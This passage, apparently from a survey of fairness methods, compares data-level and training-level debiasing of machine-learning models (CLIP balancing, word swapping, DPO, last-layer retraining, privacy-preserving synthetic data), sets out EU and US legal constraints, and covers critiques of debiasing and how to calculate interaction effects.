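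That problem is general. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) points out that one can always construct opposing causal models that fit the same data equally well, and that every method for reducing bias has to make causal assumptions. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports two equivalent causal graphs that led to different fairness outcomes. The employer can't avoid this problem by choosing an algorithmic method either. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proposes that methods for removing group information from a network's representation also depend on the causal structure of the bias in the training data.

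One way to manage without a graph is to measure something simpler. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, study how much a group's accuracy depends on its share of the training data. They compare the groups' internal representations in a pre-trained model, among examples with the same label. If these distributions differ by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for any two classifiers trained on that representation

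$$|\Delta\,\text{accuracy in a group}|\le 2\varepsilon+|\Delta\,\text{overall accuracy}|$$

where Δ is the difference between the two classifiers. With an ε of 0.02 and the same overall accuracy, changing the mix of groups can alter a group's accuracy by at most 4 points. In two large radiology models, the representations differed more by type of image than by sex or ethnicity. As predicted, balancing by sex or ethnicity had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised the average accuracy of the groups by two to three points. The measure helps to decide which data to collect, but it concerns the groups' shares of the data. It doesn't identify a correlation between group and label, or tell the employer whether removing one would do harm.

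Another approach is to learn the structure from data. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, use data from several environments, such as different hospitals. They consider three causal structures, each requiring a different kind of independence between the representation, the label and the environment. Enforcing the wrong kind discards information the model needs for prediction. Their method tries all three during training and gradually concentrates on the one that a predictive representation can satisfy. It recovered the true structure on synthetic and semi-synthetic data. The method needs at least two environments that differ in the right ways, and it can only choose among the three candidates. An employer with a single table of 1,000 records would still have to decide on the causal structure from knowledge of how the hiring worked.

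## Models trained in several stages

The methods so far assume one training run on one dataset, but most large models are trained at least twice. In *pretraining*, a model learns general patterns from a huge collection of text or images. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set chosen for a particular use. An employer screening written applications would probably download a language model that another company had pretrained on web text, then fine-tune it on the 1,000 records. Balancing those records doesn't change the web text, from which the model may already have learned that engineers are men.

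This makes the data-file test ambiguous. Suppose the employer fine-tunes the model on a balanced file and then gives the file away. The recipient could train on it last, as the employer did, train on it first, or mix it into the pretraining data. All three use the same examples but may produce different models. Recipients normally shuffle a data file before training, so the order of the stages is part of the procedure, not the data. Fine-tuning on balanced data is therefore distributional within its own stage, but it also adds a step to the overall training.

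### Balancing a billion captioned images

The largest experiment on how much the order matters used CLIP, a type of model that links images and text. CLIP has one network for images and one for captions, and training makes their outputs similar for an image and its own caption. The model can then classify a photograph by comparing it with candidate captions such as "nurse" or "pilot". In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 such models to see how far balanced data reduces bias and whether the timing of that data matters.

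They distinguish two kinds of bias. *Representation bias* is the difference between a group's share of the data and a target share. *Association bias* is the difference in how often a label occurs inside and outside a group:

$$\mathrm{RB}=\max_k\,\bigl|\pi_k-P(A_k=1)\bigr|,\qquad \mathrm{AB}=\max_{k,r}\,\bigl|P(Y_r=1\mid A_k=1)-P(Y_r=1\mid A_k=0)\bigr|$$

Here A_k is 1 for members of group k, π_k is that group's target share, and Y_r is 1 if the example has label r, such as an occupation. In the applicant table, group 1 makes up 40% of the records, so with a target of 50% the representation bias is 10 points. The association bias is the 40-point gap in hiring rates.

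Their balancing algorithm, M4 (short for Multi-Modal Moment Matching), gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1 and keeps the example with that probability. The weights should satisfy two conditions for every group and label, up to small tolerances:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,(A_k-\pi_k)\bigr]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,(A_k-\pi_k)\,Y_r\bigr]=0$$

The first condition makes group k's share of the weighted data equal to π_k. The second also makes its share equal to π_k among the examples with each label r, so the label no longer carries information about the group. With a target of 50%, the largest subset of the applicant table that meets both conditions has 80 hired and 240 rejected people from each group, or 640 of the 1,000 records.

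M4 processes examples one at a time and raises or lowers a penalty for each condition, so it can handle very large datasets and overlapping groups. If it can't meet every condition, it trades the violations off against each other. On WebLI, a collection of captioned web images, it could keep 90% of the data, probably because most of the images show no identifiable man or woman. The images had no hand-made labels, so the researchers inferred sex and occupation by applying a classifier to the images and keyword rules to the captions.

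M4 isn't especially strong on ordinary tabular data. On the Adult income data, it cut the demographic parity gap from 18.6 points to 9.1 and raised the error rate from 14.5% to 15.6%. Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach cut the gap to 1.0 points, with an error rate of 16.4%.

### What a last stage can undo

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prepared two altered versions of the data and kept the original as a third. In the first altered version, M4 balanced the sexes and removed correlations between sex and occupation. In the second, it also removed correlations between sex and about 40 proxies, such as briefcases and tools. Balancing alone may leave a model linking pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

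Each model was trained on one billion image-text pairs. Some used only one version of the data, while others switched between the original and a balanced version after 10% or 90% of training. To measure representation bias, the researchers ran each model on 8,000 general photographs and compared the average probabilities of the captions "man" and "woman". To measure association bias, they used photographs of people and compared the probabilities of occupations for men and women.

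Representation bias followed the data the model saw last, even when that data made up only 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the share of training spent on balanced data, and whether the balanced data came first or last made little difference. A likely reason is that representation bias is one overall leaning, which a little training can shift. Association bias consists of separate links between sex and many occupations, and each occupation appears in only a small part of the data.

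Association bias thus depended mostly on the combined dataset, while representation bias depended on the order of training. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on balanced data can expect to remove its general leaning towards men, but much less of its stereotyping about occupations. If only the pretraining data was balanced, a short final stage on ordinary data can bring the general leaning back. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

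Compared with balancing on sex and occupation alone, also removing correlations with the proxies reduced representation bias further but increased association bias. According to the researchers, the extra conditions compete with the original ones, so M4 balances sex and occupation less well. They add that balancing on an incomplete list of proxies can even strengthen the dependence it is meant to remove.

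After balancing, the models could still tell men from women about as well as before, so balancing did not work by removing that ability. The correction also lasted, whereas the effect of Byrd and Lipton's weights faded in networks that fit every training example. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that a model that sees billions of examples only a few times differs from those networks.

Balancing improved image classification but made the models worse at matching images with captions. M4 had removed many pictures of people, which are rare in the classification tests but appear in about 40% of COCO, one of the matching tests. Dropping pictures of people at random had the same effect.

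This drawback disappeared in a later pair of models, which used a newer training loss (SigLIP), ten billion examples, and a filter that removed images with poorly matching captions. The researchers gave these models images of one man and one woman at a time and tested which of the two each model matched to a given occupation. The gap in the table is the difference between how often a model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

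| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest occupation gap, FairFace photographs | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Largest occupation gap, UTKFace photographs | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Largest occupation gap, MIAP photographs | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| Accuracy on ImageNet without further training | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Correct COCO caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

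With a gap of 38.8 points, the model chose one sex 69% of the time, and after balancing it still did so 65% of the time. The loss, the filter and the amount of training all changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them offset the drawback.

### Swapping words before and after pretraining

For language models, the most common change to the data is counterfactual augmentation that swaps gendered words. Researchers disagree about how to classify it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) calls it "pre-model" when it changes the pretraining text and "intra-model" when it changes the fine-tuning text. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (Galea and Borg, 2025) uses it for fine-tuning but calls it pre-processing. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists it among methods based on the training process.

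Experiments on pretraining text are rare because pretraining BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words, takes more than 500 hours of GPU time. Trhlik and colleagues used a similar model that learns from only 100 million words and takes about 30 hours. They first checked that it responded to debiasing much as BERT does. Their main measure is the average of two tests of how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than an alternative, where 50% means no preference.

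Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word enlarged the text by 59%. This clearly reduced bias, and with enough training the model's language ability came close to the original's. To rule out an effect of repetition, Trhlik and colleagues also trained a model on text with the same number of random sentences duplicated, and its bias fell only slightly. Deleting toxic sentences, which made up 3.4% of the text, also reduced bias significantly, while deleting as many harmless sentences did not have the same effect.

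### Changing the text or changing the training

Galea and Borg compared a data change with a training change. They fine-tuned two English-language or multilingual models and two Maltese ones, each in two ways. One used text with added gender-swapped sentences, and the other used the original text with more dropout, which may disrupt learned stereotypes. In the table, CrowS-Pairs is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so 50 is neutral. SEAT measures how strongly sentences about men and women are associated with stereotyped topics, and lower is better.

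| Model | CrowS-Pairs: original | Swapping | Dropout | SEAT: original | Swapping | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (English) | 60.5 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| mBERT (multilingual) | 52.5 | 50.7 | 46.9 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| BERTu (Maltese) | 55.4 | 49.2 | 53.9 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| mBERTu (multilingual, adapted to Maltese) | 51.2 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

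Which method did better depended on the measure. Swapping brought the CrowS-Pairs score closer to 50 in three of the four models, while dropout gave the lower SEAT score in three. Dropout took mBERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 52.5 to 46.9, which is further from the neutral score of 50, although Galea and Borg count every fall as an improvement. In a sample of the Maltese sentences altered by swapping, a quarter contained grammatical errors.

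A larger problem is that the comparison is with the original models rather than with models trained further on the same text without either change. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) separated the effect of debiasing the text from the effect of fine-tuning, in models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Debiased text had inconsistent effects, and much of the apparent improvement may have come from the fine-tuning itself.

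The second comparison concerns chatbots, whose developers often add a stage of *preference tuning* after fine-tuning. The model then learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(r_w\mid q)}{p_0(r_w\mid q)}-\ln\frac{p_\theta(r_l\mid q)}{p_0(r_l\mid q)}\right]\right)$$

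where q is the prompt, r_w the preferred answer, r_l the rejected one, p_0 the model before this stage, p_θ the model in training, β a setting, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, trained six small open-weight models on the same prompts with ordinary fine-tuning and with DPO. One prompt, for example, is about a physicist getting ready for work. The preferred continuation describes a young woman, and the rejected one describes an older white man. They then measured the share of answers that did not follow a stereotype, in two tests. BBQ asks questions that the given information can't settle, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is more productive. FairMT-Bench consists of longer conversations. These are the averages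 over the six models:

| | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers | 51.4% | 74.8% |
| DPO on preferred and rejected answers | 58.0% | 77.4% |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning to avoid bias | 85.5% | 96.2% |

DPO did better than ordinary fine-tuning in five of the six models on each test. The difference is roughly how much of the effect a recipient would lose by training on the preferred answers with the usual loss. It reflects the data as well as the loss, because DPO also learns from the rejected answers. DPO did nearly as well when trained only on examples about gender as when trained on all types of bias, whereas ordinary fine-tuning needed the full range.

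But the gains are small. BBQ counts an answer that contradicts the stereotype as unbiased, so a model that picked one of the two people at random would score 50%, and neither kind of training moved the average far from that. The prompt, which changes neither the data nor the training, worked much better.

Developers can also rebalance the preference pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for reward models, which score answers during some kinds of preference tuning. It added pairs in which the rejected answer had a trait that the reward model wrongly favoured. The traits were stylistic, such as jargon, but the same approach could in principle target stereotypes.

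### Removing the attribute from a finished model

Some methods leave both the text and the pretraining alone and edit the model's internal representations. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from a representation z. If w is the direction that the classifier uses, the method replaces z with

$$z'=z-\frac{w\cdot z}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

With w = (1, 0), the representations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both become (0, 4), so this classifier can no longer tell them apart. The method then trains another classifier on the new representations and repeats this until no linear classifier succeeds. Trhlik and colleagues note that a nonlinear classifier often still succeeds. In their experiments, removing gender this way reduced bias, but removing race lowered accuracy without reducing bias.

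*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods for debiasing finished models, including edits to internal activations, to ten language models. Reducing one type of bias, such as gender bias, often increased another, such as religious bias, and most runs made the model less useful overall.

A projection changes the model's architecture by adding a fixed layer. But if the employer then trains a new classifier on the projected representations, the projection also changes the features in that classifier's training data, because the output of one stage is the data for the next.

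### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining uses this fact directly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first train a network on all the data in the ordinary way. They then discard its last layer, which turns the internal features φ(x) into a prediction, and fit a new one on a small dataset D_bal with equal groups:

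$$\min_{v}\ \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,D_{\mathrm{bal}}}\ell\bigl(v\cdot\varphi(x),\,y\bigr)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1$$

Only the weights v change. The last term penalizes large weights and encourages the new layer to ignore irrelevant features.

The method depends on the network having already learned the useful features during ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every water bird was on water and every land bird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

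| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not given |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Retraining the last layer roughly matched group DRO with a fraction of the compute, and it needed group labels only for the validation data. However, it had the advantage of training on those validation examples, while most of the other methods used them only to choose settings.

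The method is partly distributional and partly algorithmic. The employer could save the features φ(x) and labels of the balanced records in a file, and anyone who fitted an ordinary linear classifier to them would get the same last layer, so the correction is distributional in that sense. But the employer also chose to learn the features from all the data and then freeze them, which is a choice about training. Someone who trained a whole network on the small balanced set would lose most of the data, as with subsampling.

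Earlier work had found that retraining a model's last layer on a second dataset helped even when that dataset seemed as unbalanced as the first, which suggested that the two-stage procedure was itself a remedy. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in each stage separately, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains over ordinary training only when the second dataset was better balanced than the first, so the benefit came mainly from the data.

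They explain the earlier successes in the same way. Automatic feature reweighting, which doesn't use group labels, weights each example in the second stage in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first model gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.9. The first model gets minority examples wrong more often, so the weights balance the groups indirectly.

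The procedure still has some value of its own. On CelebA, giving the rarer class more weight throughout training led to very poor worst-group accuracy, but retraining the last layer on class-balanced data raised it to the level of the best class-balanced network. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the greater stability of fitting a linear layer to fixed features.

Differences in method and task may explain why a late stage of balanced training removed only part of the association bias in the CLIP experiments. Last-layer retraining discards the old layer completely and has to correct one known correlation, whereas the CLIP models kept all their parameters and had to unlearn associations with many occupations at once.

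Retraining the last layer can't add features the network never learned or separate features it has mixed together. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on artificial images, retraining worked less well when the misleading clue matched the label perfectly and was much easier to learn than the real one. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on realistic medical data and found that it could improve accuracy for the worst-performing group, but the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

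## Practical and legal reasons for choosing one kind

Practical constraints often settle the choice of method before anyone compares accuracy. For example, an employer that downloads a language model can't rebalance the web text it was trained on, and a statistics office that publishes a dataset can't control how others train on it.

### Who controls the data and who controls the training

In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) say that one strength of distributional methods is that a dataset's owner can apply them before releasing the data, so the debiasing doesn't depend on the recipients' ethics or expertise. They add that better data can help an old system whose training code nobody can change.

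Someone who trains a model usually has the training data too, and can choose either kind. An algorithmic method has the advantage of working on the model that will make the decisions, whereas a data owner has to guess what recipients will do with the data.

Sohn and colleagues try to reduce this guesswork by simulating a recipient. The data owner trains a network that edits the records, along with a stand-in model h that learns from the edited records in the ordinary way. The editing network minimizes

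$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(h(\tilde X),\tilde Y)\bigr]+\lambda\,\rho\bigl(h(\tilde X),A\bigr)$$

where X̃ and Ỹ are the edited features and labels, and separate limits keep them close to the originals. The penalty ρ is the strongest correlation between any function of the prediction and any function of A. It is zero if the two are independent, and 0.39 for the model that copies the applicant table. The owner then releases the edited records without h. The objective resembles a fairness regularizer, but it changes the data instead of the recipient's training.

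However, recipients must run every new applicant's features through the same editing network, which requires the applicant's group as an input. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that this may complicate distribution. It also weakens their main argument, since a recipient who skips the step loses the assurance the method was meant to provide.

### One dataset for many models

A cleaned dataset can serve many models, but a dataset tuned to one model may not help another. Sohn and colleagues tested this on CelebA photographs, with blond hair as the label and sex as the protected attribute. They compared their method with an earlier one that edits photographs to make a trained model fairer, keeping the model fixed during editing. They then trained a smaller network on each method's edited photographs. The table shows how much each network's score for violations of equalized odds fell. The score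 started at 0.39 for the larger network and 0.34 for the smaller one.

| Method | Size of edits | Reduction, larger network | Reduction, smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | Moderate | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Sohn and colleagues | Large | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Edits for a finished model | Moderate | 0.19 | about 0 |
| Edits for a finished model | Large | 0.16 | −0.07 |

The earlier method helped the network it was designed for but not the smaller one. The benefit of Sohn and colleagues' method did carry over to the smaller network, possibly because the stand-in model keeps learning as the edits change. But the smaller network was a slimmed-down version of the larger one, so this was a fairly easy test.

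They trained five types of model on the edited records from three tabular datasets. Their method generally gave slightly better trade-offs than other distributional methods. Kamiran and Calders's weights did well with boosted trees but worse than the competing methods with the other models.

### What each kind can guarantee

Sohn and colleagues prove that fairness carries over to a recipient's model under certain conditions. The stand-in must be flexible enough to represent any model a recipient might choose, and the models' predictions must change smoothly with the features. The stand-in's gain in fairness must also be large enough to outweigh the errors of both models and the effect of the edits. The predictions of boosted trees don't change smoothly, and including these models made results vary more between models. Recipients may derive new features from the edited ones, but the guarantee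 doesn't hold if they add data from elsewhere.

Removing all trace of the group from the features, as Feldman and colleagues' repair method aims to do, gives a stronger guarantee, because for any function u that a model might calculate

$$\rho\bigl(u(\tilde X),A\bigr)\le\rho(\tilde X,A)$$

Sohn and colleagues object that this loses more accuracy than necessary, because it also removes group information that a useful model would never have used.

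Agarwal and colleagues' constraint applies to the employer's own model and requires no assumptions about other people's models. However, it does not cover the next model trained on the same records, and it holds only approximately for new applicants. An employer would have to test the finished model in either case.

### The trade-off curve and the computing bill

For a single model whose training the employer controls, Sohn and colleagues' evidence favours algorithmic methods. They compared their distributional method with two algorithmic ones, a penalty on the same correlation ρ and Agarwal and colleagues' approach. Both algorithmic methods tended to give slightly better trade-off curves, as Sohn and colleagues expected, because such methods directly optimize the model that makes the decisions. They instead defend distributional methods on the grounds of old systems, control by the data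 owner, and reuse.

Algorithmic methods also tend to offer finer control, because the user can adjust λ or a limit on the gap. Sohn and colleagues compared distributional methods by the area under their trade-off curves, much as Saini and colleagues had, and reweighting scored lowest because it produced only one point on its curve.

However, reweighting is easy to make adjustable. If the employer takes the square root of each of the four weights, the hiring rates in the applicant table become 52% and 31%, about halfway between no correction and full balance. Raising the weights to other powers between 0 and 1 gives other gaps in the data, but the employer still has to train a model to see the gap in its predictions.

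Neither kind always takes less computation. Kamiran and Calders's weights require only four counts and some division, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' approach trains a new model in every round. But Sohn and colleagues' distributional method trains three networks together, and they consider it too computationally demanding to apply directly to large language models. Even a demanding distributional method may be worthwhile if many recipients use the dataset, because the owner cleans the data once, while an algorithmic method adds computation every time someone trains a model.

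### When the training records are artificial

Some organisations can't share real records at all. They can instead release artificial records with a guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's record, the generator M must satisfy

$$P\bigl(M(D)\in S\bigr)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\bigl(M(D')\in S\bigr)$$

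for every set S of possible outputs. With ε = 0.05, changing one record can make any outcome at most about 5% more likely. The guarantee survives whatever a recipient does with the artificial records, so the recipient can safely apply either kind of debiasing.

The noise that protects privacy can also make a model less fair. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tested eight fairness methods on four datasets, with three types of classifier and values of the privacy parameter ε from 0.05 to 20. The classifiers were trained on artificial records and tested on real ones. On average, the fairness methods cut the gap between groups in true positive rates by 12 percentage points and in positive predictions by 9 points, while the gap in accuracy grew by 2 points.

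Reweighting was the most dependable distributional method. It narrowed the gap in positive predictions but lost some accuracy. Learned fair representations brought the gaps close to zero but lost much more accuracy, and on Compas they sometimes left only one class in the training data. Agarwal and colleagues' approach, the better of the two algorithmic methods, kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training but removed less of the gap.

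Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that post-processing did best overall. They measured each result's distance from an ideal point with perfect predictions and no gap. The best post-processing method came closer to that point than the best distributional method in 73% of comparisons, and closer than the best algorithmic method in 79%. Their explanation is that post-processing adjusts predictions directly and doesn't have to learn a correction from noisy records.

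Post-processing's average leads were small, at 0.020 over distributional methods and 0.029 over algorithmic ones. These figures imply that the best distributional method beat the best algorithmic one by only about 0.01, which is little reason to prefer it. Post-processing also had real records for tuning, but it still did best when Angelozzi and Arcolezi replaced those with private artificial records. The two most successful post-processing methods need to know each new person's group, which the law may not allow an employer to use.

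### What developers choose

Published code gives some idea of which methods people use. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used any of 13 fairness libraries. Of the 204 projects they found, only 60 addressed a real-world problem such as credit approval or disease prediction. Most of the others were for learning or exploration.

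In the real-world projects, algorithmic methods accounted for 44.8% of the debiasing, distributional methods for 37.9% and post-processing for 17.2%. These percentages match 13, 11 and 5 cases out of 29, so algorithmic methods may lead by only two cases. Distributional methods were the most common at first, but algorithmic ones later overtook them. Resampling, the most popular distributional technique, and fairness constraints, the most popular algorithmic one, each had a 20.7% share.

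Library use is also an imperfect measure of preference. A developer can compute Kamiran and Calders's weights in a few lines of code without a library, but is unlikely to implement Agarwal and colleagues' approach that way. Companies may keep their most consequential systems off GitHub.

The available software probably influences the choice as well. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, found 62 open-source fairness tools, only 32% of which had been maintained in the past year. Half of the tools could both detect and reduce bias, mostly during training. Das and colleagues found that developers often struggled to install the libraries and to decide what fairness meant in their case. For a small team, a simple method that works with its existing software may be more useful than one with a slightly better trade-off curve.

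### European rules on data and group membership

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the data behind high-risk systems, such as those for selecting job applicants. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on which the system will be used.

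The article doesn't prescribe a debiasing method. An employer that uses a fairness regularizer still has to examine its data, and one that reweights its data still has to show that the data suit their purpose. Massaging is harder to justify under the rules because it deliberately changes labels that may be correct. The employer would need evidence that the original labels were wrong.

Both kinds of method usually need A during training, and collecting it can be a legal problem in itself. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. Sex and age are not on that list, so an employer can correct for them more easily. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use the sensitive categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The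 main conditions are:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- The provider restricts access and reuse, and doesn't pass the data to anyone else.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

The ban on sharing the data may favor distributional methods. An outside company that trains with a regularizer needs the column for A, whereas the employer could calculate weights itself and send the records without that column. But the weights can reveal what the column contained. In the applicant table, every hired member of group 0 has a weight of 0.73 and every hired member of group 1 has 2.2, so anyone who knows the formula can work out a person's group. Repeated rows reveal group membership in the same way. Subsampling is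 safer because it leaves no such mark on individual records.

Article 10 doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to delay it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect, less than a week before the duties for hiring systems were due to begin. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the amendment postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

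The negotiations also covered the rule on sensitive data. In November 2025, the European Commission originally proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems and requiring only that the processing be "necessary", not "strictly necessary". An employer that meets the 2024 conditions would satisfy either wording. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their position on a separate proposal to change data protection law itself, as the German news site Netzpolitik reports on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

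### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

US employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a group, unless the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary.

Using a different pass mark for each group can lead to a claim of disparate treatment, since two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The post-processing methods that did best in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark are therefore among the riskiest for an American employer.

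Reweighting the training data avoids this particular problem if A is not an input to the model, because the finished model then applies the same rule to everyone. A regularizer or constraint that uses A only in training also avoids it, while some distributional methods, such as the disparate impact remover, need A for every new applicant. The legal risk therefore depends less on the kind of method than on whether A affects individual decisions.

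Using A only in training may not be safe either. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer that chooses weights to change the racial balance of its hires also acts with race in mind. It can reply that New Haven took results away from people who had already sat the exam, and that nobody loses anything when a model is built before anyone applies. This defence is plausible but not certain to succeed.

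Federal policy has weakened the usual reason for taking the risk, which is to avoid liability for disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for organisations that receive federal funds. But the Civil Rights Act bans disparate impact in employment, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. States also have their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

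An employer may face less pressure from federal agencies to correct a disparity, but it may still be sued for leaving the disparity in place or for correcting it too openly by group. If an employer can find a better predictor that happens to narrow the gap, using it would be safer than either kind of debiasing.

### The objection to debiasing as such

Some critics reject the choice between the two kinds because they think both misunderstand the problem. In *Beyond Debiasing*, a report commissioned by the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), Balayn and Gürses argue that debiasing data and debiasing algorithms both treat discrimination as a statistical property of a system and neglect the varied needs of the people it affects. Parity can at most equalize outcomes within a task that someone else has chosen, even if the task itself is harmful.

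Their other main concern is that if regulators rely on debiasing, the companies that build AI systems gain the power to decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. The employer in the running example picks the groups, the criterion and the value of λ, and the applicants have no say. Balayn and Gürses want affected people to be able to contest AI systems and trigger independent audits. In a foreword, Sarah Chander of EDRi warns that a focus on debiasing may encourage wider use of systems that fundamentally discriminate.

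Balayn and Gürses also criticize EU policy documents for favouring dataset debiasing and suggesting that it guarantees fair systems. The COCO experiments support them on this point, since the networks amplified gender bias even after researchers had balanced the labels.

The best reply starts from a concession in the same report, which accepts debiasing for "the narrow applications for which it is suited". If an employer is going to use a model anyway, its applicants are better off with one that doesn't reject everyone in group 1. Measuring the gap can also provide evidence for abandoning the system. But this reply defends debiasing only as one remedy among several. New weights or a regularizer wouldn't give jobs to the 160 people the employer wrongly rejected, or change how its managers interview applicants.

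## Experiments that combine the two kinds

An employer that controls both its records and its training could reweight the 1,000 applicants and also train with a penalty or an adversary. Finding out whether the second method is worth adding takes four models, though few studies report all of them: one with only the data changed, one with only the training changed, one with both changed, and one with neither.

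### Calculating the interaction

Let gap₀ be the gap between groups after ordinary training, gap_D the gap after changing only the data, gap_T the gap after changing only the training, and gap_DT the gap after changing both. The *interaction* is the combined effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

$$I=(\text{gap}_{DT}-\text{gap}_0)-\bigl[(\text{gap}_D-\text{gap}_0)+(\text{gap}_T-\text{gap}_0)\bigr]=\text{gap}_{DT}-\text{gap}_D-\text{gap}_T+\text{gap}_0$$

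If the interaction is zero, the two effects simply add up. If it is negative, the combination leaves a smaller gap than the separate results predict, and if it is positive, a larger one. The same formula, rearranged, is

$$I=(\text{gap}_{DT}-\text{gap}_D)-(\text{gap}_T-\text{gap}_0)$$

which is the effect of the training change on the altered data minus its effect on the original data.

A combination can succeed even when the interaction is positive. Suppose the gap starts at 30 points and either method alone reduces it to 10. The separate reductions add up to 40 points, which would leave a gap of −10. Since a gap can't be negative, the interaction is at least +10 even if the combination removes the gap completely. It is therefore worth checking separately whether the combination beats the better method alone.

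### A gate that helps only on balanced data

The gated model of Han and colleagues, which has an extra encoder for each group, shows the most striking interaction. They tested it on tweets labelled happy or sad, with dialect as the protected attribute. The gaps below are differences in true positive rates between African American English and Standard American English, combined over the two labels.

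| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 31.0 | 21.5 |
| With the gate | 65.2 | 13.8 |

Balancing alone reduced the original 31.0-point gap by 9.5 points, and the gate alone increased it by 34.2. If these effects were additive, using both would produce a gap of 55.7 points. The actual gap with both was 13.8, so the interaction is −41.9 points.

The makeup of the training set explains this result. Of its 100,000 tweets, 40% are happy and in African American English, 40% are sad and in Standard American English, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. A classifier that used only the dialect to predict the label would be right 80% of the time.

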